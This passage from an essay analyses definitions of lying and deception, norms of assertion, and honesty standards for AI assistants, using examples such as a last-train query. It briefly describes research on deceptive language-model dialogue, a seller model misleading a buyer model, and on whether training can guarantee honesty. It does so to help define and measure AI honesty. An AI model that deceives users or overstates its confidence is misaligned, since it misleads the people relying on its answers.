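In the third case, A and B both have a credence of 0.8 that *p* is true. A says that it is, expecting to raise B's credence a little. A is trying to tell the truth, but B's credence already matches A's, so any change moves it away from A's. Krauss isn't committed to calling this a lie, because he offers only a necessary condition for lying. Benton objects that if expected damage is what makes liars blameworthy, A would be just as blameworthy here as in the second case whenever the expected damage was the same.

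The amounts will usually differ. By the Brier score, the most error A could expect to cause in the third case is 0.04, and only if B became certain. In the second case, A would expect to cause that much by moving B from 0.9 to just over 0.92. Still, under this explanation, A deserves a little blame for sincerely telling B something they both think probable, and many people would not blame A at all.

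Krauss replies to all three cases. He says that Benton's only reason for calling the first a lie is that it meets the belief requirement, which is the point in dispute. He adds that A can't intend to deceive B about *p* when nothing could change B's mind, and that rational people are rarely that certain.

He argues that whether a statement is a lie can depend on its audience, using the example of a speaker in a white sweater who says "I am wearing a blue sweater", first to people who can see it and then to people who are blind. If lying requires an intent to deceive, only the second statement is a lie. The example depends on that assumption, which his own requirement avoids. Without it, the two statements would be classified the same way, because sighted people would also become less accurate if they somehow trusted the speaker.

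On the third case, Krauss says that B's credence might not change at all, since B could think that A would have said the same thing with a lower credence. Anyone still troubled by the case could require that a liar not believe what she says, or that her credence in it be below some number *x*. This would exclude the case, but it would give up much of what the argument had gained. Someone would have to choose *x*, and Krauss's question about the $100 theft applies to that choice too.

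A referee for Krauss's article raised the opposite problem. Suppose A has a credence of 0.6 in *p*, and B has a credence of 0.9. A says that *p* is false, knowing that B's evidence will keep B's credence from falling much below 0.6. A thinks the statement is more likely false than true but expects it to make B more accurate. Krauss accepts that this isn't a lie on his account. He points out that A doesn't intend to deceive B, and considers the verdict an acceptable drawback even for people who think that lying doesn't require such an intent.

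### Separating the lie from the deception

Marsili retells Benton's first case with Kermit and Elmo. Kermit is certain that there are cookies in the jar, but he tells Elmo there are none, knowing that Elmo is already certain of this. Marsili argues that on most accounts of deception Kermit is still trying to deceive Elmo, because his testimony gives Elmo a further reason to keep a false belief. This answers Krauss better than insisting that the case is obviously a lie, because it identifies something Kermit does to Elmo. That effect can't be measured as a change in credence, since Elmo's credence is already 1 and can't rise.

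If such lies are wrong in the same way as other lies, expected damage can't be what makes lying wrong. Marsili, who thinks lying is wrong because it breaks a norm of sincerity, proposes using both ideas. Insincerity would define a lie and determine how wrong it is as a lie. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and expected damage would measure how wrong they are as such. Marsili adds that the measure still needs refining, because Kermit's attempt to deceive Elmo has an expected damage of 0.

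The economics article *Lying and deception in games* (2020) makes a similar division. It uses a loose form of the traditional definition of lying, so judging whether someone has lied requires an agreed interpretation of the words but no prediction of how the audience will take them. It reserves "deception" for statements or actions that give the audience incorrect beliefs.

This division is useful to developers because they can check for lies using the AI's credence and the meaning of its answer, without knowing anything about the user, whereas checking for deception also requires a model of the user. The reply about the last train would pass the first check and fail the second, with an expected damage of 0.08. Reporting both results seems fairer than calling the reply either a "lie" or an "honest answer".

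### A listener with no prior opinion

Much of the trouble in Benton's cases comes from B's starting credence. One possible repair is to ignore B and calculate the damage for an imaginary listener who starts at 0.5. The table compares the two calculations, using the Brier score and assuming that a plain assertion brings the imaginary listener's credence to 0.9, as it does the traveller's. The final credences for Benton's second and third cases are example values for a slight rise.

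| Case | Speaker's credence in what she says | Actual listener's credence | Expected damage to the actual listener | Expected damage to the imaginary listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benton's first | 0 | stays at 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Benton's second | 0 | 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Benton's third | 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.85 | 0.0025 | −0.08 |
| The referee's | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| The last train | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

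The repair handles all three of Benton's cases as he states them. The first two now meet the requirement equally, and the third no longer meets it. But the new requirement is just a cut-off on the speaker's credence, halfway between 0.5 and the credence an undecided listener would have after hearing a plain assertion. Here the cut-off is 0.7, and under the Brier score it can never exceed 0.75. This is less arbitrary than choosing a number that seems to amount to belief, because researchers could measure how far plain assertions move people.

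But Benton's third objection still applies at lower credences. If A and B both have a credence of 0.6 in *p* and A sincerely asserts *p*, A's assertion meets the repaired requirement. Krauss's explanation of blame is also lost in the repair, because in Benton's first case the only person whom A makes worse off is imaginary.

With more than two possible answers, it is unclear what having no opinion means. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.6 that the train leaves from platform 1 at a station with four platforms. A traveller who is undecided between "platform 1" and "some other platform" starts at 0.5. If the answer "platform 1" raises her credence to 0.9, the midpoint is 0.7, which is above 0.6, so the assistant expects the answer to do damage. A traveller who thinks all four platforms equally likely starts at 0.25. If she also ends at 0.9, the midpoint is 0.575, which is below 0.6,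 so the assistant expects the same answer to help her.

### Repeated lies about a coin

These calculations concern a single assertion and treat the listener's trust as fixed. Trpin and colleagues simulated a listener who hears many assertions and adjusts her trust as she goes. They measured the damage she suffered, not the damage the speaker expected.

In the simulations, a magician has eleven coins whose chances of landing heads run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. He picks one and tosses it 500 times in front of a player, predicting the result before each toss. The player tries to work out which coin he picked, starting with equal credence in all eleven. She updates her credences by Bayes' rule after hearing each prediction and again after seeing the coin land. The magician knows which coin he is using, so if it lands heads 70% of the time and he predicts tails, his credence in that prediction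 is 0.3.

The player's trust is the number of correct predictions so far plus 1, divided by the total number of predictions plus 2. It therefore starts at 0.5, a level at which she ignores what the magician says. She treats "heads" as evidence for a coin that favours heads when her trust is above 0.5, and for a coin that favours tails when it is below.

In the simplest kind of lying, the magician always predicts the less likely side. The researchers also simulated a magician who secretly tosses the coin and reports the opposite result, and one who foresees each result and predicts the opposite. They varied how often he lied and ran each combination 1,000 times, for a total of 363,000 simulations. They scored the player's credences across all eleven coins with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. They preferred it to the logarithmic score because the logarithmic score has no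 upper limit, so one player who had almost ruled out the right coin could distort an average.

When the magician lied constantly, the player did worst when he was between 60% and 90% confident that his prediction was false. If the coin always landed heads, she soon learned that he was always wrong and assumed the opposite of what he predicted. If the coin was fair, she learned that his predictions were useless and ignored them. A single assertion to a trusting listener has the greatest expected damage when the speaker's credence in it is 0, but over hundreds of assertions such a speaker loses the listener's trust, and a less certain liar does more harm.

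Sincere overconfidence did nearly as much damage as lying. The player's trust settled at about 0.7 when the magician always predicted the more likely side of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and at about 0.3 when he always predicted the less likely side. She drew almost the same conclusions from his predictions in both cases. This supports Krauss's claim that harm doesn't change sharply at a credence of 0.5. Trpin and colleagues still classify the sincere predictions as misleading or "partial truth-telling", but conclude that people should make plain assertions only when highly confident.

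Part of the damage comes from the player counting every repetition as fresh evidence, even though a magician who always says "tails" soon stops giving her new information. With a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, this can push her towards believing it is the 90% coin. In the simulations of this kind of lying, 19% of players never reached a credence of 0.5 in the right coin, while every player who ignored the magician did. A player who noticed that the prediction never changed would have done better, so the result may not hold for more sophisticated listeners.

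The pattern also faded when the magician lied less often. If he lied in about 60% of his predictions, the player's trust settled near 0.5 and she largely ignored him. The pattern persisted when she trusted him by default for the first 5 to 50 tosses, which is closer to how people treat strangers.

Unlike most listeners, the player also sees immediately whether each prediction was right. A traveller finds out whether the last train left at 23:40 only if she goes to the station, and people may never check an assistant's answers about history or medicine. Trpin and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a clever liar could build up trust before starting to lie. They offer their result as a hypothesis to test on people. The result gives developers some reason to worry about answers with middling credences, but it doesn't show how much those answers harm real users.

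### Assumptions about many listeners

An assistant that answers millions of people usually knows little about any of them. Krauss says that expected damage depends on the speaker's credence, her estimates of the listener's starting credence and trust in her, and her scoring rule. He thinks general knowledge about listeners is often enough to make these estimates. A doctor who has never met a patient still knows roughly how much patients trust doctors, and any speaker can assume that most people are nearly certain that snow is white.

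The LessWrong post deals with uncertainty about listeners by averaging over the speaker's model of them, which can hide large differences between listeners. Suppose half the travellers who ask about the last train start at 0.5, and the other half, who have heard that services end early, start at 0.2. The assistant's reply takes all of them to 0.9. The expected damage is 0.08 for the first group and −0.07 for the second, so the reply would harm half the users and help the other half, but the average damage is only 0.005.

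Krauss accepts that a single statement can be a lie to one listener and not to another. He compares it to tipping over a raft carrying one person who can swim and one who can't. This is a reasonable view of blame, but a developer who applies a single rule to everybody must decide whether to judge a statement by its effect on the average user or on the user who suffers most.

The midpoint formula also assumes that the listener would end up with the same credence whether the claim was true or false. This can fail, as in the LessWrong post's example of a patient who describes strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist. He expects her to become confident of some diagnosis that he thinks unlikely. If he measures damage by how far her credences end up from his own, he should expect his description to do some. But he also expects her to be right, and so to be less surprised by the truth. A developer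 whose users include doctors or railway staff would need to consider how those users combine an answer with what they already know.

One way to avoid guessing is to simulate the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had one language model talk to another that had no instructions to be suspicious. In one task, the first model played a seller who knew a house's true features, and the second played a buyer. The researchers used a model to estimate the buyer's beliefs before and after the conversation, and defined *belief misalignment* as how much further from the truth those beliefs had moved. Twenty people also rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.788 with these ratings, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements.

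This is some evidence that people judge deception by its effect on the listener. But the seller knew the facts, so the experiment didn't test a speaker with a credence of 0.6. The measure also uses absolute rather than squared distance, so such a speaker would minimise the expected error by making the listener certain. It also assumes that the listener trusts the speaker, and many users don't.

How much users trust an assistant also depends on its record. The forum post *maybe lying can't exist* gives the example of someone who says "dog" while pointing to a dog 80% of the time and to a tree 20% of the time. A child might conclude that "dog" means a dog with a probability of 0.8. Similarly, if users learned that an assistant's plain answers were right 60% of the time, a plain answer would raise an undecided user's credence only to 0.6. An assistant with a credence of 0.6 would then do no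 damage by giving a plain answer.

But real assistants give plain answers at many different credences. Suppose a well-calibrated assistant has a credence of 0.6 in half of its plain answers and 0.99 in the other half. About 80% of them will be right. An undecided user who knows this will move to about 0.8 whenever she hears one. If the assistant's credence is 0.99, this improves her expected Brier score by about 0.20. If it is 0.6, her expected score worsens by 0.03, because she can't tell which kind of answer she has received.

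## Judging an assertion by the rules for when one may assert

The traveller could learn more from a plain answer if speakers followed a rule about when they may give one. Such a rule is called a *norm of assertion*. Most philosophers who study these norms try to describe a rule that people already follow, but a developer could also impose one.

### The knowledge norm

The best-known proposal is Timothy Williamson's *knowledge norm*, under which one may assert something only if one knows it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion gives two observations that Williamson offers in support of the norm.

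It sounds odd to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining", even though the sentence could easily be true. The knowledge norm would explain why the sentence sounds odd. A speaker who obeyed the norm in asserting it would know both halves. If she knows the first half, she knows that it is raining. If she knows the second half, then she does not know that it is raining, because nobody can know a falsehood. This is a contradiction, so nobody can properly assert the sentence.

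Williamson's other observation is about lotteries. Suppose the organisers of a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets and one winner have held the draw but haven't announced the result. A friend tells a woman who holds one ticket, "Your ticket did not win." His credence in this is 0.9995. Williamson thinks she could still criticise him, because he had only the odds to go on and spoke with an authority he lacked. A large enough lottery would bring his credence as close to 1 as one likes, and she could still make the same criticism.

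The knowledge norm permits some assertions at lower credences than the friend's, so it does not require a credence of 1. Someone who has read the winning number in a newspaper may tell the ticket holder that she lost, even if the chance of a misprint keeps his credence at 0.999. Any minimum credence low enough to permit his assertion would also permit the friend's. The two speakers differ in the kind of evidence they have. Similarly, an assistant that has just read tonight's timetable might know when the last train leaves, while one that has worked out a likely time from the usual pattern of services might not, even if its credence is higher.

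Whether a speaker knows something also depends on facts outside her mind. Imagine two assistants that read equally reliable timetables and each have a credence of 0.99 in what they say. If one timetable is wrong, only the assistant that read the other obeys the norm. Williamson allows that it is reasonable to assert what one reasonably believes one knows. Keith DeRose calls such an assertion "secondarily" proper even when it is "primarily" improper. This distinction makes the norm easier to apply to a model, since a developer can examine the model's grounds without knowing whether the assertion is true. But it also makes the norm harder to test because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it isn't clear whether people's intuitions about what one may say concern primary or secondary propriety. A defender can therefore explain away an intuition that conflicts with the norm by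 assigning it to the other category.

### Stricter and looser rivals

Jason Stanley thinks the norm is stricter and that one may assert only what is certain on one's evidence. *Certainty and Assertion* (Vollet 2020) defends a similar view, on which the standard for being "certain" changes with context. This is partly a response to the objection that people assert many things without being certain of them.

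Other philosophers require less than knowledge. Igor Douven's norm requires rational belief. Jennifer Lackey's requires only that the claim be reasonable to believe and that the speaker assert it for that reason, whether or not she believes it herself. Lackey's norm would let an assistant repeat well-supported medical advice even if its own credence in that advice was only 0.3. The same answer would be a lie under Marsili's comparative condition, which sets the threshold at 0.5.

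Supporters of weaker norms explain the lottery case differently. Jonathan Kvanvig's norm requires a justification that leaves no need for further inquiry, and with a lottery one always has to wait for the result. Matthew Weiner, who thinks an assertion need only be true, says that the flat statement leads the ticket holder to infer that her friend has heard the result. Weiner's explanation is the most useful for a developer. A traveller who hears a flat "23:40" will probably infer that the assistant has looked the time up. If it hasn't, the reply has misled her about the assistant's evidence, even if the time is right.

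Experiments haven't settled which norm people follow. John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory is not quite complete, so her evidence for a claim is strong but inconclusive. When the claim was false, a clear majority said that she should not assert it. But when another speaker made a blameless mistake, slightly more than half denied that his statement was incorrect in any sense. Kneer (2018) reported that people tended to say speakers should assert some false claims. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* attributes this result to a design flaw and describes follow-up studies that again favoured a norm requiring truth. The paper presents the knowledge norm as beyond reasonable doubt. However, a finding that assertions should be true supports Weiner's norm as well as Williamson's, and a developer can't use it to determine how much evidence a speaker needs.

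### The case for weak assertion

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that people may properly assert things they don't know, and even things they think are probably false. They rely on examples of ordinary conversation:

- John is bringing a takeaway to dinner. Liam's credence is 0.55 that it will be Indian, 0.25 Chinese, 0.15 Thai and 0.05 Italian. Asked what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian."
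- Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. Asked who will win, Jill says, "It'll be Claire." Her credence is 0.25.
- A contestant on a game show says that all she knows about the start of the Seven Years' War is that it was in the 1700s. The host tells her to guess, and she says, "The war started in 1760."

Mandelkern and Dorst find nothing wrong with any of these answers. In another of their examples, Miriam has entered a lottery with one ticket out of 2,000 instead of saving for retirement, and they think it is fine to tell her she isn't going to win. This is very close to the statement Williamson considers improper.

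They support these judgements with evidence about how people ask for and report assertions. "What do you think will happen?" is an ordinary way to get someone to make a plain statement. After hearing Liam's answer, a listener can report that Liam thinks John will bring Indian food, but not that Liam is certain of it.

The reply to the argument about rain uses the game show. The contestant may say that she doesn't know when the war started and then say that it started in 1760. But she can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." Her guess was acceptable by itself, so the combined sentence must be odd for some reason other than her not knowing what she asserted. It is just as odd to say "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't." If such oddities revealed the norm of assertion, we could assert only what we were absolutely certain of.

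Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively suggest that speakers must *act* as if they are certain while making an assertion. This would allow the contestant to admit her doubts in her next sentence. They concede that they can't explain why people would have such a rule. If people have it, a confident manner is part of making any assertion, so it is poor evidence of how confident the speaker is.

Their own norm is to say the strongest thing one believes about the question being discussed. They think belief is also weak, in that one believes whatever follows from one's best guess. A good guess balances accuracy against informativeness. "John will bring something for dinner" is almost certain to be true but tells Liam's friends nothing useful. The right balance depends on context. A shop assistant can point a customer towards the butternut squash without being sure it is there, while a witness under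 oath needs to be more careful.

### Are these assertions or guesses?

Benton and Peter van Elswyk, among others, would say that Liam, Jill and the contestant are predicting or guessing, and that these acts have looser rules than assertion. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that this begs the question unless someone can tell a guess from an assertion without relying on the rules in dispute, and they know of no way to do so. Guesses and assertions use the same kind of sentence, and both sound odd when the speaker adds "but I don't know". Defining an assertion as presenting something as true doesn't help, because guesses and conjectures do this too (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007, current version).

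Another relevant difference is what the listener knows about the speaker's evidence. Liam's friend knows that John hasn't arrived with the food, Jill's colleague knows that nobody can foresee the draw, and the host has just heard the contestant say that she doesn't know, so they can all discount the answer accordingly. In one of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples, a parent tells a child, in vivid and confident detail, how a meteor killed the dinosaurs. The child lacks such knowledge and may well take this as established fact, which makes the example less convincing.

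The traveller is more like the child than like Liam's friend, because railway companies publish departure times and she has no reason to suspect a guess. Mandelkern and Dorst discuss a similar case, in which someone who really needs to deposit a cheque asks whether the bank is open. They agree that a speaker who isn't sure shouldn't say "It's open", although "I think it's open" would be fine. They explain that the person needs to know whether the speaker knows, and only the hedged answer reveals that he doesn't. The last train home matters at least as much as depositing a cheque, so even on this very permissive account, the assistant should not give its plain reply at a credence of 0.6.

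### The best-guess standard

Friedl and colleagues, who also prove that training based only on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, state the best-guess standard formally. Suppose a question asks for the value of some variable *Y*, and the agent answers *y*. The answer is honest if and only if, for every possible value *ŷ*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the agent observes).

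The probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. There is no minimum credence, and if two answers are tied as the most probable, both are honest.

For the assistant with credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in platforms 1 to 4, only "platform 1" is honest. The standard treats the other three answers as equally dishonest, even though the assistant thinks platform 2 is three times as likely as platform 4.

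Friedl and colleagues chose to study plain answers because they find them conceptually clearer than reported credences, and because language models mostly make plain statements in conversation. They acknowledge that a question can have other meanings, for which honesty would need a different definition. Someone asking about *Y* might want to know whether there is any value the agent *believes* to be correct. For the platforms, the honest answer would be "no" if belief requires a credence above 0.4. The questioner might instead want the agent's credences, in which case the honest answer is the four numbers. A third possibility is the expected value, meaning the average weighted by probability. Platforms can't be averaged, but suppose the same four credences were for a delay of 1, 2, 3 or 4 minutes. The best guess would be 1 minute and the expected value 2 minutes. An assistant that said "2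 minutes" would be honest or dishonest depending on what the question meant, so anyone testing a model needs to make the meaning clear.

The result also depends on how a question divides up the possibilities. If the traveller asks which platform the train leaves from, the honest answer is "platform 1". If she then checks by asking, "Does it leave from platform 1?", the honest answer is "no", because the assistant's credence that it doesn't is 0.6. Both answers meet the standard, but they contradict each other.

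Mandelkern and Dorst's trade-off also allows vaguer answers. As a rough illustration, suppose a true answer earns one point for each platform it rules out, and a false answer earns nothing. "Platform 1" has an expected score of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, "platform 1 or 2" has 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and "not platform 4" has 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the assistant should say "platform 1 or 2". But the traveller can wait on only one platform, so naming the right one might be worth 4 points. "Platform 1" would then have the highest score, 1.6. If a false answer also lost 3 points, the scores would be −0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and "not platform 4" would have the highest. A developer who adopted this norm would have to choose the points, which would largely determine what the assistant said.

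If belief is as weak as Mandelkern and Dorst think, the traditional definition of lying handles the platform example better than it first seemed to. An assistant whose best guess is platform 1 believes that the train does not leave from platform 2. It would be lying if it said "platform 2" but not if it said "platform 1", which agrees with the best-guess standard. But this holds only if the definition uses "believe" in the weak sense. *Strong belief is ordinary* argues that even if the words "believe" and "think" refer to a weak attitude, other ordinary expressions for belief don't, so the ordinary concept may still be strong. A developer who wants the best-guess standard would do better to adopt it directly than to rely on a disputed meaning of "believe".

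### Improper assertions and lies

A speaker can break a norm of assertion without lying. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. The linesmen wrongly report that a player is offside, and the referee repeats their call. Under the knowledge norm his call is improper, because it was false and so he didn't know it. But nobody would call him a liar, because he gave his best guess.

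Turri, Benton and Ben Holguín nevertheless defend the *knowledge account of lying*, on which a speaker lies only if she says something she knows to be false. Turri argues that lying is a way of cheating at assertion, and that to cheat is to break a rule knowingly. He concludes that if the rule is to assert only what one knows, a liar asserts what she knows to be false.

Marsili points out in *Lying: Knowledge or Belief?* that this doesn't follow. Someone who knowingly breaks the knowledge norm knows that she *doesn't know* her claim to be true. She need not know that it is false, and may even believe it on a hunch. The assistant with a credence of 0.6 is in this position if it recognises that it doesn't know when the last train leaves. Its reply would therefore be a lie under Turri's premises, but not under the definition he draws from them.

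Marsili also gives several counterexamples to the definition. In one, Pinocchio sees Lucignolo steal an apple from Berlicche and tells Berlicche that Eugenio took it. Pinocchio's twin, Malocchio, has the same experiences and says the same thing, but he lives in a world where an evil demon deceives everyone about everything. Malocchio can't know anything about the theft, so on the knowledge account only Pinocchio lied. Marsili thinks that if one of them lied, so did the other, since they had the same evidence, beliefs and intentions.

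A more everyday version involves a debt of 15 liras. Pinocchio has 20 liras in a hidden pocket but says he doesn't have 15 on him. Another twin, who also put 20 liras in a hidden pocket, says the same, unaware that some of the money has fallen out through a hole. Even if he still has more than 15 liras, he doesn't know it, because only luck kept more from falling out. It would still be strange to call him honest because of the hole.

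Holguín suggests that the twins may deserve similar criticism because their mental states are alike, even if only one of them lied. Marsili replies with a case where they aren't alike. Pinocchio becomes convinced at a séance that his late grandfather left all his money to Auntie Sue. Out of spite, he tells her that it went to charity. His twin learns from a notary that she inherited the money, and tells her the same lie. Only the twin who spoke to the notary knows who inherited the money, but both seem to have lied.

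The last case is the most relevant to a system with credences. Currocchio is fairly confident, but not certain, that he put nutmeg in a curry. A guest with a mild nutmeg intolerance asks about it, and he says there is none because he can't be bothered to cook something else. On the knowledge account he isn't lying, because knowledge requires outright belief. Holguín would class such statements as bullshit. Marsili objects that Holguín needs a separate explanation for each kind of counterexample, while a definition based on credence handles them all without separate explanations.

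The knowledge account would also be a poor standard for training. A model could avoid being classed as lying just by being unsure, and two copies of a model in identical internal states could receive different labels because of facts neither could detect.

### Applying norms to AI systems

These norms may not apply to language models. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. Models with only their initial training fail the first condition. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second. They also consider whether people can use an AI system to make assertions on their own behalf.

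If they are right, the assistant can't lie, since lying requires an assertion. But the traveller could still miss her train, and a railway company that provided the assistant might be responsible for what it told her. A developer can also require a model's outputs to meet a norm without deciding whether they are assertions, much as an editor can set standards for a timetable.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal of this kind, Owain Evans and colleagues suggested that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard doesn't require anyone to show that the system believed the opposite or intended to deceive. A system can violate it even by giving its best guess, if it should have realised how unreliable the guess was. But somebody has to decide what probability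 of error is unacceptable, and the answer presumably varies with the stakes. A 40% chance of error might be acceptable in a film recommendation, but it seems too high when someone asks what time the last train home leaves.

The table applies the other rules to the reply "The last train leaves at 23:40" at three credences. In the 0.2 case, the assistant gives the remaining 0.8 to a departure at 23:10. In the 0.99 case, the assistant has read tonight's timetable.

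| Rule | Credence 0.2 | Credence 0.6 | Credence 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty norm | improper | improper | depends on the standard for "certain" |
| Knowledge norm | improper | improper | proper if the time is right |
| Reasonable-belief norm | improper | depends on how much confidence belief requires | proper |
| Mandelkern and Dorst's norm | improper | improper when much depends on the answer | proper |
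| Best-guess standard | dishonest | honest | honest |
| Knowledge account of lying | not a lie | not a lie | not a lie |

The best-guess standard, like the comparative condition, gives the assistant no reason to speak differently when its credence is 0.6 than when it is 0.99. The knowledge norm does, but under that norm the reply at 0.6 is improper, which is not the same as dishonest. Weiner's explanation of the lottery case suggests a way to connect impropriety with dishonesty, since an improper reply may also mislead users about the assistant's evidence. The strength of this argument depends on what users expect.

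### A duty to retract

An answer that was proper when the assistant gave it can turn out to be wrong. The philosopher John MacFarlane holds that a speaker must retract an assertion that proves untrue, and American lawyers have a professional duty to correct false statements of material fact they have made to a tribunal. In *Honest but Wrong*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) propose a similar duty for artificial agents, *persistent honesty*, under which an agent should retract an assertion it no longer believes if it thinks the listener still finds the assertion credible.

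They prove, within their logical model, that a duty to be honest at the time of speaking never requires a retraction. If a speaker believed her statement when she made it, she was honest then, and nothing she learns later changes that. In their example, a legal assistant tells a client that he has 30 days to appeal, then learns that the limit is 15. Staying silent breaks no rule against dishonest utterances, but it violates persistent honesty. A rule based on consequences also requires the correction while the client can still appeal. Once the deadline has passed, that rule permits silence, but persistent honesty still requires the assistant to tell him.

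The proposal extends the earlier logical model that treats anything missing from an agent's list of beliefs as false, and it has the same problem with uncertainty. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.99 that the last train leaves at 23:40 and tells the traveller so. It then sees a notice about engineering work, and its credence drops to 0.5. If 0.5 is too low for the claim to stay on the list, the model requires the assistant to tell her that the claim is false, and counts that statement as honest. But the assistant doesn't think the claim is false. It should tell her, while she still has time to catch an earlier train, that it is no longer sure.

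## Judging hedged and numerical statements

An assistant that isn't sure when the last train leaves can say so with a hedge, such as "probably", or with a number, such as "60% likely". Both kinds of statement can still be dishonest. Judging them requires comparing the speaker's credence with the confidence their words convey.

### Confidence held and confidence expressed

Marsili places the confidence a speaker holds and the confidence her sentence expresses on separate scales. For illustration, he puts "certainly" at 1, "probably" at 0.75 and "perhaps" at 0.5, though he says only the order of the words matters. An assertion is insincere if the two levels of confidence differ significantly. This can happen when a speaker makes a plain assertion while unsure, hedges while certain, or holds one middling degree of confidence and expresses another.

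Suppose George, a political leader, has a credence of 0.75 that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. He could overstate his confidence by saying "Certainly Iraq has weapons of mass destruction", or understate it by saying "Perhaps Iraq has weapons of mass destruction". The gap between his credence and the confidence he expresses is 0.25 in both cases, but "certainly" seems more insincere. Marsili's explanation is that such words show how confident the speaker is and also set how firmly he commits himself to the truth of the claim. George commits himself more firmly when he says "certainly", so his insincerity breaks a stronger commitment. Listeners also tend to see an understatement as a prudent way to avoid saying more than one knows.

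"Perhaps" may weaken a speaker's commitment so much that she no longer asserts the claim. Marsili treats "Perhaps Plato will quit smoking tomorrow" as a supposition, and someone who says "Perhaps tomorrow I will buy you an elephant" has not made a promise. Since lying requires an assertion, he concludes that a speaker who says "perhaps" while certain that the claim is false misleads her listener but does not lie.

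Understatement can still do serious harm, as when a manufacturer is certain that a car's brakes will fail but writes to the owners that the brakes "may perhaps" fail. The philosopher Gabriel Falkenberg called overstatements "hard lies" and understatements "soft lies". Marsili rejects these labels, partly because the size of the gap matters as well as its direction. The manufacturer's gap of 0.5 is twice George's.

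Expected epistemic damage doesn't fully explain why overstatement seems worse. If a listener adopts exactly the confidence George expresses, she ends up 0.25 from his credence either way, and the Brier score penalises both errors equally. The logarithmic score penalises the overstatement more. If George expressed 0.95, he would expect to add 0.23 to the listener's penalty compared with reporting 0.75, but only 0.09 if he expressed 0.55. However, this score penalises moving too close to 0 or 1, whether that overstates or understates his confidence. If his credence were 0.25, understating it as 0.05 would be worse than overstating it as 0.45. Marsili's account in terms of commitment therefore explains something that accuracy doesn't.

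### What "60% likely" means

Suppose the assistant says, "It's 60% likely that the last train leaves at 23:40." This could be a claim about the world, the evidence or the assistant's state of mind, and different things would make it dishonest in each case.

Reading the number as a claim about the world makes most sense for something like a biased coin, which has a certain chance of landing heads. The railway company has already decided when tonight's last train leaves, so the nearest equivalent is a claim about frequency, that the last train leaves at 23:40 on 60% of nights like this one. The statement is then dishonest if the assistant thinks the frequency is different. But an assistant whose best estimate is 60% may think 55% and 65% nearly as plausible, so its credence in *exactly* 60% is low. Under the comparative insincerity condition, its sincere estimate would be a lie. A developer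 who chose this reading would have to treat the number as approximate, or ask only whether it was the assistant's best estimate.

The number could instead describe how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Marsili notes that philosophers distinguish this kind of certainty from a person's own confidence, and that work on lying generally concerns the person's confidence. For example, a station clerk with a strong hunch might have a credence of 0.9 but recognise that the notices he has read support only 0.6. He can honestly say "60% likely" if the number describes the evidence, but if it expresses his own confidence, he is understating that confidence by 0.3.

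A statement about the speaker's state of mind may describe her confidence or express it. Marsili discusses this difference in connection with "certainly". If "certainly *p*" describes the speaker as being certain, someone with a credence of 0.9 in *p* knows the description is false, so she would count as completely insincere although she nearly believes *p*. The descriptive reading becomes absurd with numbers, since a speaker with a credence of 0.61 would be saying something false about herself whenever she said "60%". If she is expressing her confidence, she is off by only 0.01. Marsili thinks people use these words in both ways but usually to express confidence, and he keeps the ordinary comparative condition for literal descriptions.

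Treating a stated probability as an expression of the model's confidence suits a test of honesty, because a developer can compare it directly with the model's credence, and a proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting that credence. But an honest probability is a good guide for a user only if the model is also well calibrated.

### Faithful uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) make a very similar comparison in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They compare a claim's *decisiveness* with the model's *intrinsic confidence* in it. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based only on the response. They estimate intrinsic confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers agree, which is one of several ways to estimate a credence.

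A response expresses *faithful uncertainty* if the two quantities match. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes this as a form of honesty. On their account, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. A faithful model can therefore be confidently wrong, which they call an honest mistake.

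The usual measure is *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. Researchers calculate it as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and a second model, the judge, picks out the claims in the answer.
2. The judge rates the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1.
3. The researchers sample more answers to the same question, typically 20. The model's confidence in a claim is 1 minus the share of these answers that contradict it.
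4. The faithfulness of the response is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence, ignoring the direction of the gap.
5. The researchers sort the responses into ten equally wide bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the ten results.

Suppose the assistant says flatly that the last train leaves at 23:40, and 8 of 20 further answers contradict that statement, so its confidence is 0.6. If the judge rates the reply's decisiveness at 0.9, its faithfulness is 0.7.

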